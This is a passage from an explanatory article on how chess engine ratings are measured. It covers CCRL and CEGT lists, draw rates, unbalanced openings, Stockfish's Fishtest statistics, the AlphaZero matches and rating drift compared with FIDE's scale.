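Neighbouring engines are often too close to separate. Stockfish 17.1 led Torch by 7 points, with error margins of 10 and 14. CCRL also lists the probability that each engine is really stronger than the one ranked below it. For Stockfish this was 83.3 per cent, which leaves about a one in six chance that Torch was stronger under CCRL's test conditions. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that Stockfish 17 ranked below Stockfish 16.1, which ranked below a version from June 2023, and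 called the site unreliable. Chance alone can produce such an order when successive versions differ by less than their error margins.

The printed margin is probably too wide for engines that draw very often. When nine games in ten are draws, the total score varies little from one sample of games to another. A rough calculation from Reckless's wins, draws and losses gives a margin of about 5 points instead of 13. BayesElo's figure is larger because its model predicts many more decisive games.

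Testers often have engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, so the two results are related, particularly if the opening favours one side. According to the documentation of *Pentanomial Ordo*, an independent rating script, Ordo's error margins are wrong for such pairs because it treats the two results as unrelated.

A rating's error bars don't cover the choice of anchor, time control, opening books, hardware or opponents. Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 3766, 3822 and 4101 on three CCRL lists, with error margins of 13 points or less. All three ratings can be accurate because each list is a separate pool.

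### CEGT and the missing 200 points

CEGT also tested Reckless 0.9.0. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported that it entered the group's main list in fourth place on 8 March, rated 3612 ± 11 after 2,500 games on one processor. Three weeks earlier, Schüle had given Stockfish 18 the same rating, also on one processor. The list, which contained 2,112,177 games, is still called 40/20, but engines now play at ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

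CEGT's blitz list is larger, with 4,189,730 games, but it has not been updated since June 2025 because the group has no one to administer it. A third list, which lets engines think during the opponent's turn, stopped at 599,510 games for the same reason. CEGT has not always adjusted its time controls for hardware as CCRL does. In a 2020 *CEGT* thread, a tester explained that the group's list at 25 minutes plus eight seconds made no such adjustment and ran each engine on one processor core.

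CEGT calculates its ratings with Ordo. In July 2020 Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, observed that the two main lists agreed at around 3500. Among engines of roughly strong amateur strength, about 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings were mostly 200 to 250 points higher. Other members of the forum supplied examples from somewhat stronger engines:

| Engine | CCRL | CEGT | Difference |
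|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz 10, 4 processors | 2830 | 2659 | 171 |
| Fritz 10 | 2778 | 2622 | 156 |
| Fritz 9 | 2742 | 2576 | 166 |
| Fritz 8 Bilbao | 2700 | 2506 | 194 |
| Rebel Century | 2543 | 2379 | 164 |

Kaufman attributed the difference to the rating programs. Thinking time doesn't seem to be the reason. Modern Times recalled that both groups had originally based their time controls on similar Athlon processors, and thought the controls were still broadly comparable.

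Draws explain the pattern. CCRL was then using BayesElo's default draw parameter, which suited weaker engines. Strong engines draw much more often, and for them BayesElo turned the same scores into smaller rating differences than Ordo did. CCRL's ratings therefore fell more slowly than CEGT's going down from 3500, and the shortfall accumulated through the chain of opponents. The drop from 3500 to Deep Fritz 10 is 841 points on CEGT's scale and only 670 on CCRL's. From Deep Fritz 10 down to Rebel Century, the lists agree closely, at 280 and 287 points. So for those two engines, the whole disagreement arose above Deep Fritz 10, where draws were most frequent.

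Adding a constant to one list could have made the two lists agree at 2400 instead of 3500, so their agreement at 3500 is not evidence that either was accurate at that level.

Forum members also argued about which list was closer to human ratings. Kaufman suspected that the correct ratings lay between the two lists' figures. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, pointed out that Rebel Century had drawn a four-game match 2–2 in 2001 with the grandmaster Loek van Wely, then rated 2714. On the human scale, a player with CEGT's rating of 2379 would be expected to score half a point in those four games, and one with CCRL's 2543 would be expected to score 1.1. Four games are weak evidence, but the result fits the higher rating better. Jon Dart, whose engine Arasan is on both lists, said there was no accurate way to convert either list's ratings into human ones.

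## How can engines that nearly always draw be told apart?

Reckless drew nine games in ten on CCRL's blitz list, and draws become more common as engines improve. Stockfish's developers fit a model to games the engine plays against itself at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. The test site Next Chess Move gives the September 2026 version of the model in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), its page for one development version of Stockfish. According to the model, a position that Stockfish evaluates as exactly even, with about three quarters of the material left, ends in a draw 98.7 per cent of the time. In *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*, written for the December 2022 version, the developers predicted that this figure would approach 100 per cent.

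The normal starting position is close enough to even that much weaker programs can sometimes draw from it. In *Real engine ELO*, a forum discussion started by De Billoëz (2026), Peter Berger described playing current versions of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, against Crafty, an old program that CCRL once used as a benchmark. He reported that Crafty always got at least one draw in about ten games from the normal starting position.

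Frequent draws keep scores near 50 per cent. If 90 games in 100 are drawn, an engine that wins the other ten scores 55 per cent, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only 35 points. A 2016 experiment recorded in Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* shows that this effect grows with thinking time. Andreas Strangmüller played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself for 3,000 games at each time setting, giving one side twice as much time as the other.

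| Time for the slower side | Time for the faster side | Lead from doubling | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s + 0.2 s a move | 10 s + 0.1 s | 144 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| 80 s + 0.8 s | 40 s + 0.4 s | 112 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% |
| 320 s + 3.2 s | 160 s + 1.6 s | 93 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| 2,560 s + 25.6 s | 1,280 s + 12.8 s | 51 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% |

The lead fell from 144 points to 51 partly because the extra time helped less. The side with more time won 7.7 games for every loss in the fastest match and 4.3 in the slowest. But even if that ratio had stayed at 7.7, the additional draws would have cut the lead to 63 points.

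### Openings near the border between win and draw

Testers usually start the games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. If the advantage is too small, both engines hold the draw, and if it is too large, both win with it. The most useful positions are near the border between a draw and a win, where slightly better play can change the result. Testers can easily find these positions using Stockfish's evaluations. According to *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, an advantage of 1.00 means that Stockfish has a 50 per cent chance of winning against itself at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. Stefan Pohl, a tester who compiles widely used sets of unbalanced openings, selects positions with evaluations close to 1.00, such as 0.90 to 1.10.

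To keep the match fair, each engine plays both sides of every position. Suppose White has the advantage, and engine A wins with White in the first game. In the second game, B has White but only draws, so A wins the pair 1½–½. If B had also won with White, the pair would have ended 1–1, as if both games had been drawn, and A's win would not have been evidence that A was stronger.

Pohl (2026) used such openings for 27,000 games between Stockfish 19 and nine other versions or close relatives of Stockfish, at 30 minutes plus five seconds a move. White, which started with the advantage, won 36.4 per cent of the games. Black won 40 games, or 0.1 per cent, and the rest were drawn. The engines differed in how often they converted the advantage or defended against it. Stockfish 18 scored 45.8 per cent in 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, which put it 30 points behind with an error margin of 8. Those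 games took about five days.

Stockfish's developers have also compared the two kinds of opening in matches of 71,680 games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. The table gives the results from Stockfish 17's side.

| Time for each side | Openings | Rating lead | Pairs won | Pairs level | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s | Balanced | 108 | 19,151 | 16,073 | 616 |
| 10 s + 0.1 s | Unbalanced | 165 | 28,889 | 6,509 | 442 |
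| 60 s + 0.6 s | Balanced | 72 | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s | Unbalanced | 164 | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 |

With balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 shrank by a third when both engines had six times as long to think. Measured by thinking time, however, its advantage grew. The developers estimate that Stockfish 14 would need about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in the faster games, and about 16 times as much in the slower ones. The 72-point lead correctly predicts scores from balanced openings, but it is a poor guide to how much the engine had improved.

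*Useful data* recommends a measure that leaves out level pairs altogether:

game-pair Elo = 100 × log₁₀((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 2–0 + pairs lost 1½–½))

For the slower games, this gives nearly the same result with balanced openings (205) as with unbalanced ones (221). These numbers are on a different scale from ordinary ratings, however, and "gamepair Elo" doesn't always mean the same thing. Next Chess Move (2025) uses the term for the ordinary formula with each pair of games treated as a single game. In one set of 20,000 games reported there, the lead is 106 points when counted by game and 232 when counted by pair.

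The choice of openings can reverse a close result. When Stockfish 14 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move and Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds plus 0.1, Stockfish 17 led by 7 points from unbalanced openings and trailed by 5 from balanced ones. Unbalanced openings don't always widen the gap between engines. In very fast games, at five seconds plus 0.05 per move, the developers found a gap of 628 points between Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 15 with unbalanced openings and 661 with one of the balanced sets. Unbalanced openings matter most when engines are strong enough, and have enough time, to draw from nearly every balanced position.

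John Kominek, another tester in the *Real engine ELO* discussion, measured how well individual starting positions separate engines. Kominek used the positions of Chess324, a variant in which the kings and rooks start on their usual squares. Each side's bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which leaves 18 arrangements for each side and 324 combinations, including the normal starting position. For each position, Kominek used the games that began there to calculate the average rating difference between two groups, the ten highest-rated engines and twelve engines rated about 160 points lower.

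| Position's rank at separating the groups | Measured gap | Evaluation in pawns | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 245 | +0.34 | 51.6% |
| 2nd | 232 | −0.04 | 52.5% |
| 3rd | 230 | +1.01 | 43.2% |
| 323rd | 85 | 0.00 | 78.8% |
| 324th | 84 | +0.04 | 80.7% |

The normal starting position was third worst at separating the groups and had the third-highest draw rate. Chance presumably exaggerates the extremes somewhat, since they are the highest and lowest of 324 measurements. Still, the same engines can evidently look much closer together or further apart depending on the starting position.

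Kominek was surprised that many balanced positions separated the engines well. The second-best position had an evaluation of almost exactly zero, and the best was symmetrical. The evaluation is therefore only a rough guide to which positions are useful. Kominek suggested playing a very large number of games, then keeping the openings that separated the engines best, and thought this might speed up Stockfish's own testing.

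### How Stockfish accepts a change

Most changes to Stockfish are worth one or two rating points at most, so the project needs enormous numbers of games to detect them. Volunteers provide the computers through a public system called Fishtest, which plays the changed version against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a proposed improvement must pass a test at 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and then another at 60 seconds plus 0.6. The author can then submit the change for review, but the maintainers may still reject it.

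Both stages use a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. Its advantage is that the number of games isn't fixed beforehand, so clearly good or bad changes need fewer games. The test compares two hypotheses. For a proposed improvement at the faster time control, they are:

- H0: the new version is no stronger than the old one.
- H1: the new version is 2 points stronger, measured in normalised Elo.

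As results arrive, Fishtest calculates how many times more probable they are under H1 than under H0 and takes the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio (LLR) starts at zero, and the change passes if it reaches 2.94 or fails if it reaches −2.94. These thresholds limit the chance of a wrong decision to about 5 per cent when either hypothesis is exactly true, because 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or 19. At the slower time control the hypotheses are 0.5 and 2.5 points, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. A change that makes no difference at either speed should therefore pass both stages less than once in 400 attempts.

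Normalised Elo compares an engine's lead with the random variation in its results:

normalised Elo = 347.4 × (s − ½) / σ

Here s is the average score per game and σ is the standard deviation of a single game's result. Fishtest estimates σ from pairs of games by multiplying the standard deviation of a pair's average score by the square root of two. The constant 347.4 is 800 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. With this constant, normalised and ordinary Elo agree for small leads when there are no draws and the games are independent, because σ is then ½.

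Ordinary Elo is less suitable for setting the hypotheses, because the same lead may take many more games to detect with one set of openings than with another. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that with normalised Elo, the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the opening book. In the slower games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, the lead works out at about 178 normalised points from balanced openings and 494 from unbalanced ones. The number of games needed falls with the square of the normalised lead, so establishing the same superiority would take roughly an eighth as many games with unbalanced openings.

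A test from May 2026, reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1635* (2026), shows the calculation. The change was a bug fix that nobody expected to make Stockfish stronger, so the test only had to rule out a significant loss of strength. H0 was a loss of 1.75 normalised points and H1 was a gain of 0.25. After 61,792 games, the new version's pairs were:

| Score in the pair | 0–2 | ½–1½ | 1–1 | 1½–½ | 2–0 |
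|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 134 | 6,534 | 17,373 | 6,727 | 128 |

The new version had scored 50.146 per cent, for an ordinary lead of 1.0 point. The standard deviation σ was 0.2406, so the normalised lead was 347.4 × 0.00146 / 0.2406, or 2.11. For small differences,

LLR ≈ n × (b − a) × (x − (a + b)/2) / 347.4²

where n is the number of games, x is the measured lead, and a and b are the leads under H0 and H1. With a = −1.75 and b = 0.25, the midpoint is −0.75, and the LLR is 61,792 × 2 × 2.86 / 120,687, or 2.93. Fishtest reported the same figure and passed the change. (The result is very slightly below 2.94, presumably because the system corrects for tests overshooting the bound.)

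Analyzing the games in pairs saved computing in this test. Half of the games were decisive, but in most pairs the two engines scored equally. Treating the games as independent would have given a standard deviation of 0.354 instead of 0.241, so the same evidence would have required more than twice as many games.

Genuine improvements can take much longer to confirm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a change to how Stockfish reuses stored search results, which needed 434,784 games to pass its first test. The new version won 111,417 games and lost 110,528, a lead of about 0.7 ordinary rating points. A rating list with error margins of 10 points could not detect such a change, but these gains add up. The Stockfish team announced that Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost.

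The test is used to choose between two hypotheses, and a pass doesn't measure the gain precisely. The result also applies only to games against a nearly identical version of Stockfish. Pohl found a 30-point gap between Stockfish 18 and 19 in games with far more thinking time. That gap is smaller than the announced maximum, but both figures come from Stockfish playing Stockfish.

### Engine tournaments

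Tournaments pit engines against opponents from other projects, usually on powerful hardware. The best known is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* lists four main events in each season: a league season, a knockout cup, a Swiss tournament and an event with shuffled starting positions. Engines work their way up through the leagues to the Premier Division, whose top two play a 100-game Superfinal. In Season 21, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*, each engine had 120 minutes per game plus ten seconds a move. A tied match would have gone to 16 rapid games and then, if still tied, to eight blitz games.

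TCEC also relies on unbalanced openings. An African Chess Confederation report on Season 23 explains that engines had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Occasionally the bias is too large and the opening is "busted", meaning that both engines win when they have the better side. The results of selected Superfinals, which Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists, show draws falling by more than half even as the engines improved:

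| Season | Ended | Runner-up | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 24 | April 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| 26 | June 2024 | Leela Chess Zero | 31 | 52 | 17 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

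Stockfish's losses rose along with its wins, as expected if each engine won more often with the favoured side. Stockfish won Season 29 by 59–41, its twelfth victory in a row. That score corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo points, but 100 games make only 50 pairs. If the results of pairs vary about as much as they do in Fishtest, the margin of error is around 35 points either way.

A Superfinal also tests whether the programs work properly. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, Leela lost on time in a drawn position after shuffling pieces for a long time, which meant Stockfish won both games of that pair. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) suggests that a bug in Leela's time management was probably responsible.

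Chess.com needed an anchor when it introduced ratings for its Computer Chess Championship, which has separate bullet, blitz and rapid events. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) describes how the engine Ethereal, running on 90 processors, played engines from CCRL's blitz list under CCRL conditions and achieved a performance rating of 3578. Chess.com fixed Ethereal at that rating in both its blitz and bullet lists. Stockfish was then 213 points above Ethereal in blitz and 127 above it in bullet, although it had played only 179 bullet games. By the time Stockfish 16 came out in mid-2023, Stockfish had won the championship's 19th bullet, 20th blitz and 20th rapid events.

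### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The most disputed engine match took place outside any tournament. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8 in 100 games from the normal starting position. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, drew 72 and lost none. Its 64–36 score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. In another 1,200 games, played from twelve popular human openings, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, which corresponds to a smaller lead of 78 Elo points.

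Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the conditions of its match against AlphaZero made the result hard to interpret. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time in simple positions for critical ones, an ability its programmers had put much work into. The version used was a year old and ran on 64 threads, far more than its developers had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book, and that AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised neural network chips, which have no obvious equivalent in ordinary processors.

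The memory objection was plausible. *Useful data* reports later tests in which cutting Stockfish 15.1's memory from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 95 points, at a time control of four minutes plus 2.4 seconds a move. Those tests used a different version of Stockfish running on one thread, so the 95 points can't simply be subtracted from AlphaZero's lead.

DeepMind published a second set of matches in *Science* in December 2018. The main match had 1,000 games at three hours plus 15 seconds a move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish 8 now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tablebases, as in the 2016 TCEC Superfinal, which the same version had won. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6.

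That score, 574½–425½, corresponds to a lead of 52 points, about half the lead in the first match. Better conditions for Stockfish may explain some of the reduction. But the draw rate also rose from 72 to 84 per cent, as one would expect with longer thinking times, and AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every loss. Because DeepMind changed the time control, hardware and memory together, the scores can't show how much each change mattered.

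The additional matches addressed several objections separately. AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. It won matches from common human openings and from the TCEC's 2016 opening positions, and still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. These results make it hard to attribute the 2017 victory to poor settings alone. The hardware objection remained because the two programs still used different kinds of processor. Stockfish 10 had also come out by the time the paper appeared.

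Other programmers used DeepMind's published method to build Leela Chess Zero, which anyone could test. In February 2019 it lost the TCEC Superfinal to a newer Stockfish, 50½–49½. A year later the Stockfish team rated Stockfish 11 about 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. DeepMind never released AlphaZero or entered it in a public tournament, so nobody could find out whether that gain, measured between versions of Stockfish, would have been enough to beat it.

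## Do engine ratings drift when no human holds them in place?

Engine ratings often change when no engine has become stronger or weaker, and people tend to call every such change drift. Sometimes every rating moves by the same amount, and sometimes the gaps between the same engines widen or narrow. Ratings can also go wrong when engines in one part of a pool stop playing engines in another, because no results then keep the two sets of ratings comparable.

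If every engine's rating shifts by the same amount, the predicted scores don't change. If the spread of ratings changes, the predicted score changes for every pair of engines with different ratings. When parts of the pool stop playing each other, predictions become less reliable mainly for pairs from different parts.

### Moving a whole list

In 2012 CCRL subtracted 100 points from every rating on its lists. Banks explained in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that its ratings had been far higher than those on other lists, as many people had pointed out. But CEGT lowered its own ratings by 200, so it went from about 50 points below CCRL to about 150 below.

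Adam Hair, a CCRL member, said in the same discussion that most of the group had agreed its ratings were too high, and that the cut was definitely not meant to improve statistical accuracy. Piotr Cichy, a forum member, suggested giving one well-known engine the same fixed rating on every list. Other engines' ratings could still have differed between lists, just as CCRL and CEGT ratings agreed only near the top in 2020.

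Hair also raised the more radical idea of giving up any comparison with human ratings and setting CCRL's top engine at zero. Every other engine would then have a negative rating that showed how far it was behind the leader. Martin Sedlak had already suggested this to CEGT, but pointed out that users ask for a rough rating as soon as an engine appears and compare it with FIDE's. Engine authors also like to pass marks such as 2700. Dan Honeycutt's reaction was "Yuck", since anybody with some chess experience has a feel for what 1000, 2000 or 3000 means.

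One member, posting as CRoberson, supported Hair's plan, arguing that the ratings were poorly correlated with human ones anyway. Each processor in CRoberson's computer ran six times as fast as CCRL's reference machine, so nearly every engine was stronger there than its listed rating implied, and some gained more than others. Mincho Georgiev wanted the opposite, with strong FIDE players estimating the rating of a single program, which would then serve as the anchor.

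Setting the leader at zero would have caused a drift of its own. An engine 50 points behind the leader would be rated −50. If somebody then released an engine 40 points stronger than the old leader, the first engine would drop to −90 even though it hadn't changed. Fixing an old engine's rating avoids this, because the program will still play the same way in ten years if someone runs it on equivalent hardware. CCRL has kept ratings in the familiar range.

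### Stretching the list

Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed in January 2024 that many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list had fallen by about 120 points. Vanthoor, who writes the engine Rustic, had expected its current version to be rated around 2170, but now expected about 2050. Engines near 3000 had moved much less, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50 points.

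The ratings on CCRL's lists spread apart because of a change in how they were calculated, not because of new games. CCRL had replaced BayesElo's default draw parameter and first-move advantage with values estimated from each list's own games. The new draw parameter was higher, so the same surplus of wins implied a larger rating gap. CCRL announced that the distance from the bottom of the list to the top had become similar to Ordo's.

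Kaufman estimated from Vanthoor's description that ratings had spread out by somewhat over 10 per cent around a point at 3000 or a bit higher. The reported changes fit a 12 per cent stretch around 3170. An engine rated 2170, which is 1,000 points below that level, would fall to 2050, which is 1,120 points below it. An engine rated 3600 would rise to 3652.

The same weaker engines had gained about 70 points not long before, when CCRL removed games played at old time controls. An author who compared a new version's rating with an older version's rating from a year earlier could therefore have mistaken either recalculation for progress or failure. Comparing both versions on the current list avoids this problem, since each recalculation covers them both.

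### One engine, two speeds

De Billoëz began the January 2026 discussion by pointing out that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and about 3600 on its slower one, so at least one rating seemed to be wrong. John Kominek, the tester who had measured how well different openings separate engines, replied that both could be right. CCRL doesn't play blitz versions of engines against slow ones, so the two lists are separate pools, and the ratings in each describe how its members perform against one another.

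The ratings even put the two versions in the wrong order if they are read as a single scale. Stockfish plays better with more time, so the version rated 3600, which had more time, should beat the one rated 3800.

Kominek's explanation was the spread. At fast time controls engines make more mistakes, and the stronger engine has more chances to punish them. With more time both sides defend better, and a larger share of games end in draws. Suppose that both lists rated some ordinary engine at 2800 and that Stockfish stood 800 points above it on the slower list. If blitz stretched every difference by a quarter, Stockfish would stand 1,000 points above it there, at 3800. (This is only an illustration, because the level of each list is a separate choice and could contribute to the gap as well.)

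Kominek measured the effect by giving engines a fixed number of nodes, or positions searched, for each move. From Stockfish 12 onward, the differences between versions were largest at budgets between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁸ nodes (roughly 16,000 to 262,000). Below that range, the engines were too weak to exploit each other's mistakes. On the hardware used in major engine tournaments, Kominek put blitz at roughly 2³¹ nodes a move, rapid at 2³⁴ and classical chess at 2³⁷. All three are far above the range where the differences peak, so more time brings the engines closer together. Strangmüller's matches between two copies of Komodo fit this account, since doubling one side's time gained less as the games got slower.

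Games between engines using fast and slow time controls could put both speeds on one scale. De Billoëz suggested having engines at rapid time controls play reference engines at classical ones. Kominek compared such reference engines to astronomy's standard candles, objects of known brightness that astronomers use to work out distances, but he knew of nobody who had done this and thought it would take a lot of computing. Linking CCRL's blitz and slower lists would be easier, though its testers had shown no interest. SSDF used to do something similar whenever it bought faster computers, playing the new machines against the old ones so that both belonged to the same pool.

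### Stockfish measured only against itself

Ratings can go far wrong even inside a single pool when its parts are poorly connected. Kominek showed this in an experiment run on 1 January 2023 and described from memory three years later. The players were Stockfish versions 10 to 15.1 at many search budgets. Versions 10 and 11 evaluated positions with hand-written formulas. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network to evaluate them, and the versions from 12 onward were much stronger.

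Kominek set the overall level of the ratings using an old engine, Gaviota 1.0, and its rating on CCRL's slower list. Up to 2¹⁸ nodes a move, almost every setting played all the others within about 1,000 rating points of it. Beyond that, each engine version played only against itself at other node budgets. Stockfish 15 at 2²² nodes, for example, played Stockfish 15 at 2¹⁸ through 2²¹ and at the next two budgets above. The highest settings, at up to 2²⁹ nodes (about 537 million), had the fewest opponents. Stockfish 11 at 2²⁹ may have played only one match, 648 games against itself at half the budget, while at 2¹⁴ it had played tens of thousands of games.

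Above the cutoff, the ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 with no sign of slowing. The ratings of versions 12 to 15.1 rose less steeply, converged, and levelled off at around 3600. Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 10 would lose badly to Stockfish 15.1 at the same budget, although its 400-point lead implies that it would score 91 per cent.

A rating built up from self-play depends on how badly the engine plays when it searches less. Stockfish 10 and 11 kept exploiting mistakes by versions of themselves that searched less, so each doubling of the search budget added a sizeable rating gap, and the gaps added up over eleven doublings. Later versions were harder to beat even when they searched little. Kominek found that they could always draw a certain percentage of games from the Chess324 starting positions, however deeply the opponent searched.

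Guaranteed draws put a limit on the measured gap. If the weaker side can always draw a fraction q of the games, its score can't fall below q/2, and so the lead of the stronger side can't exceed

400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q)

If half the games are certain draws, the rating gap can be at most 191 points. That limit falls to 89 points when 75 per cent are certain draws, and to 35 at 90 per cent. As the budget grows, more positions become safe, so each doubling of the budget adds fewer points. A version of Stockfish could thus get a lower rating for defending better, because in games against itself, better defence means fewer wins.

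Kominek later played the missing matches between versions. The table covers two of them, both played by Stockfish 11 at 2²⁹ nodes. It shows Stockfish 11's rating lead calculated from each match alone and the lead Kominek got by fitting all the games in the pool together.

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead from the match | Lead from the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, 2²⁸ nodes | 122 | 487 | 39 | 44.7 | 15.4 |
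| Stockfish 10, 2²⁹ nodes | 123 | 475 | 50 | 39.3 | 27.5 |

Stockfish 10 received a somewhat higher rating than Stockfish 11 in the self-play experiment, but it was 39 points weaker when the two played each other. Games between different versions correct their order, because ratings that put Stockfish 10 on top can't account for its losses to Stockfish 11. In the connected pool, Stockfish 11 at 2²⁹ nodes scored 42.5 per cent over 6,480 games and ended with a rating of 3809.

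Cross-play still can't give every pair of engines the right rating gap. Doubling Stockfish 11's search budget gained it 45 points in a match against itself, but only 15 in the joint fit. By a rough calculation, the match result has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Apparently the extra search helped less against the rest of the pool than against the same program. When Kominek calculated ratings from different parts of the database, games by Stockfish versions up to 11 stretched the scale and games by versions from 12 onward compressed it. The overall list was a compromise between them. Tomic suspected something similar in 2000, arguing that games between programs with the same weaknesses exaggerate their differences.

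Kominek concluded that testers should keep versions as strongly connected as they can, because otherwise they may get systematic errors much larger than the printed error bars.

### Can jointly fitted ratings inflate?

De Billoëz wondered whether the blitz ratings were inflated. Kominek answered that the concept doesn't apply to engine lists, because they calculate every rating at once from all the results. Engine lists don't transfer points between players the way human federations do, so points cannot accumulate over time. Kominek preferred the terms "compression" and "dilation", partly because "inflation" implies a fault that needs fixing.

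Stefan Pohl, the tester who compiles unbalanced openings, disagreed, writing that computer ratings always inflate, at slow time controls as well as fast ones, and that this was very well known. As evidence, Pohl recalled that SSDF, whose engines had three minutes a move, had lowered its list by 100 points about twice in 20 years.

SSDF's corrections were all downward, though only the one in 2000 was that large, so the Swedish ratings evidently kept rising above what results against humans justified. It is harder to show the same for later lists. CCRL and CEGT made their 2012 cuts after comparing their ratings with other engine lists, so the cuts show only that the lists disagreed. CCRL's 2024 correction raised the top engines' ratings. Rebel Century's drawn four-game match with van Wely suggests, if anything, that both lists rated it too low.

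A stretched scale can produce what Pohl described without any points entering the pool. Suppose a list exaggerates every rating difference by a quarter and is anchored to an engine correctly rated at 2400. If the best engine should be rated 2600 on the human scale, it will appear at 2650. Some years later, the best engine should be rated 3200 and appears at 3400. The error at the top has grown from 50 points to 200, although no old rating has changed. Somebody who looks only at the top of the list will see inflation, but subtracting a constant from every rating to correct the top would make the lower ratings too low.

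Kominek's claim also needs a condition, because a joint fit determines only the differences between ratings, and their level still depends on the anchor. Suppose a list has two engines rated 2400 and 2200, and testers add a third that is 400 points stronger than the better one. To keep the average at 2300, its default anchor, Ordo must give the three engines 2633, 2233 and 2033, so both old engines lose 167 points. If the new engine were instead 400 points weaker than the lower-rated one, both would gain 167. Testers who added many weak engines would therefore inflate all the existing ratings, even if every calculation was a joint fit.

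This can't happen if the anchor is a single engine with a fixed rating, such as Gaviota in Kominek's experiment. So Kominek was right that joint fitting removes the leak of points that affects human ratings. But joint fitting alone doesn't keep the overall rating level fixed, and removing old games was enough to move many CCRL ratings by 70 points.

Anyone can check engine ratings for drift by playing an old version against new opponents and seeing whether it regains its old rating. Human pools have no player of fixed strength unless an engine joins. In the Lichess forum thread *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, a user of this online chess server noted that three of its bots, maia1, maia5 and maia9, had each lost more than 100 rating points in three years. These bots are trained to imitate human players at particular levels. The user assumed their strength was constant and concluded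 that ratings on the site had deflated by a similar amount. That is plausible if the programs had not changed, but regular opponents may also have learned how to beat them.

### The human scale moves too

Anchoring an engine list to human ratings would prevent drift only if the human scale were stable, and FIDE's ratings have both shifted and stretched. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, compared expected and actual scores in five years of games at standard time controls. FIDE's table predicts that players rated 200 points above their opponents will score 76 per cent, but they scored 68, which corresponds to a gap of only 131 points. Players rated near 1000 scored 19 per cent against opponents near 1400, where the table predicts 8.

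Improving juniors could in principle explain this, since they do better than their ratings predict while older players do worse. Sonas tested this explanation in a supplementary report of the same title. Sonas (2023) found that players aged 20 to 38, as a group, scored exactly what their ratings predicted in games from 2015 to 2021, 55.2 per cent. Sonas then looked only at 2022–2023 games in which both players were in that age range. When players from neighbouring 200-point rating groups met, the lower-rated side scored 34 per cent at every level below 2000, against an expected 25 or 26 per cent. Gaps of nearly 200 points therefore produced the scores expected from gaps of 117.

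Another check started at 2000 and worked downward. A player 200 points weaker than a 2000 player should score 24 per cent against them, but the players who scored 24 per cent were rated around 1700. Those who scored 24 per cent against 1700 players were rated around 1390, and the next step, which required some extrapolation, led to about 1000. There were evidently three 200-point steps in strength between 2000 and 1000, not the five that the ratings implied. Both methods suggested that 1,000 rating points covered about 600 points' worth of playing strength.

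Sonas thought the most likely cause was the formula for a new player's first rating. Between 2010 and 2013, players who entered in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so they had probably started too low. Players who entered above 2000 lost points, so they had started too high, and the two errors mostly cancelled out. After 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and the errors no longer balanced. Each wave of underrated newcomers took points from established players, who became slightly underrated themselves and took points from others. Ratings near the bottom fell most and those at the top fell least, so the gap between them widened as ratings fell overall.

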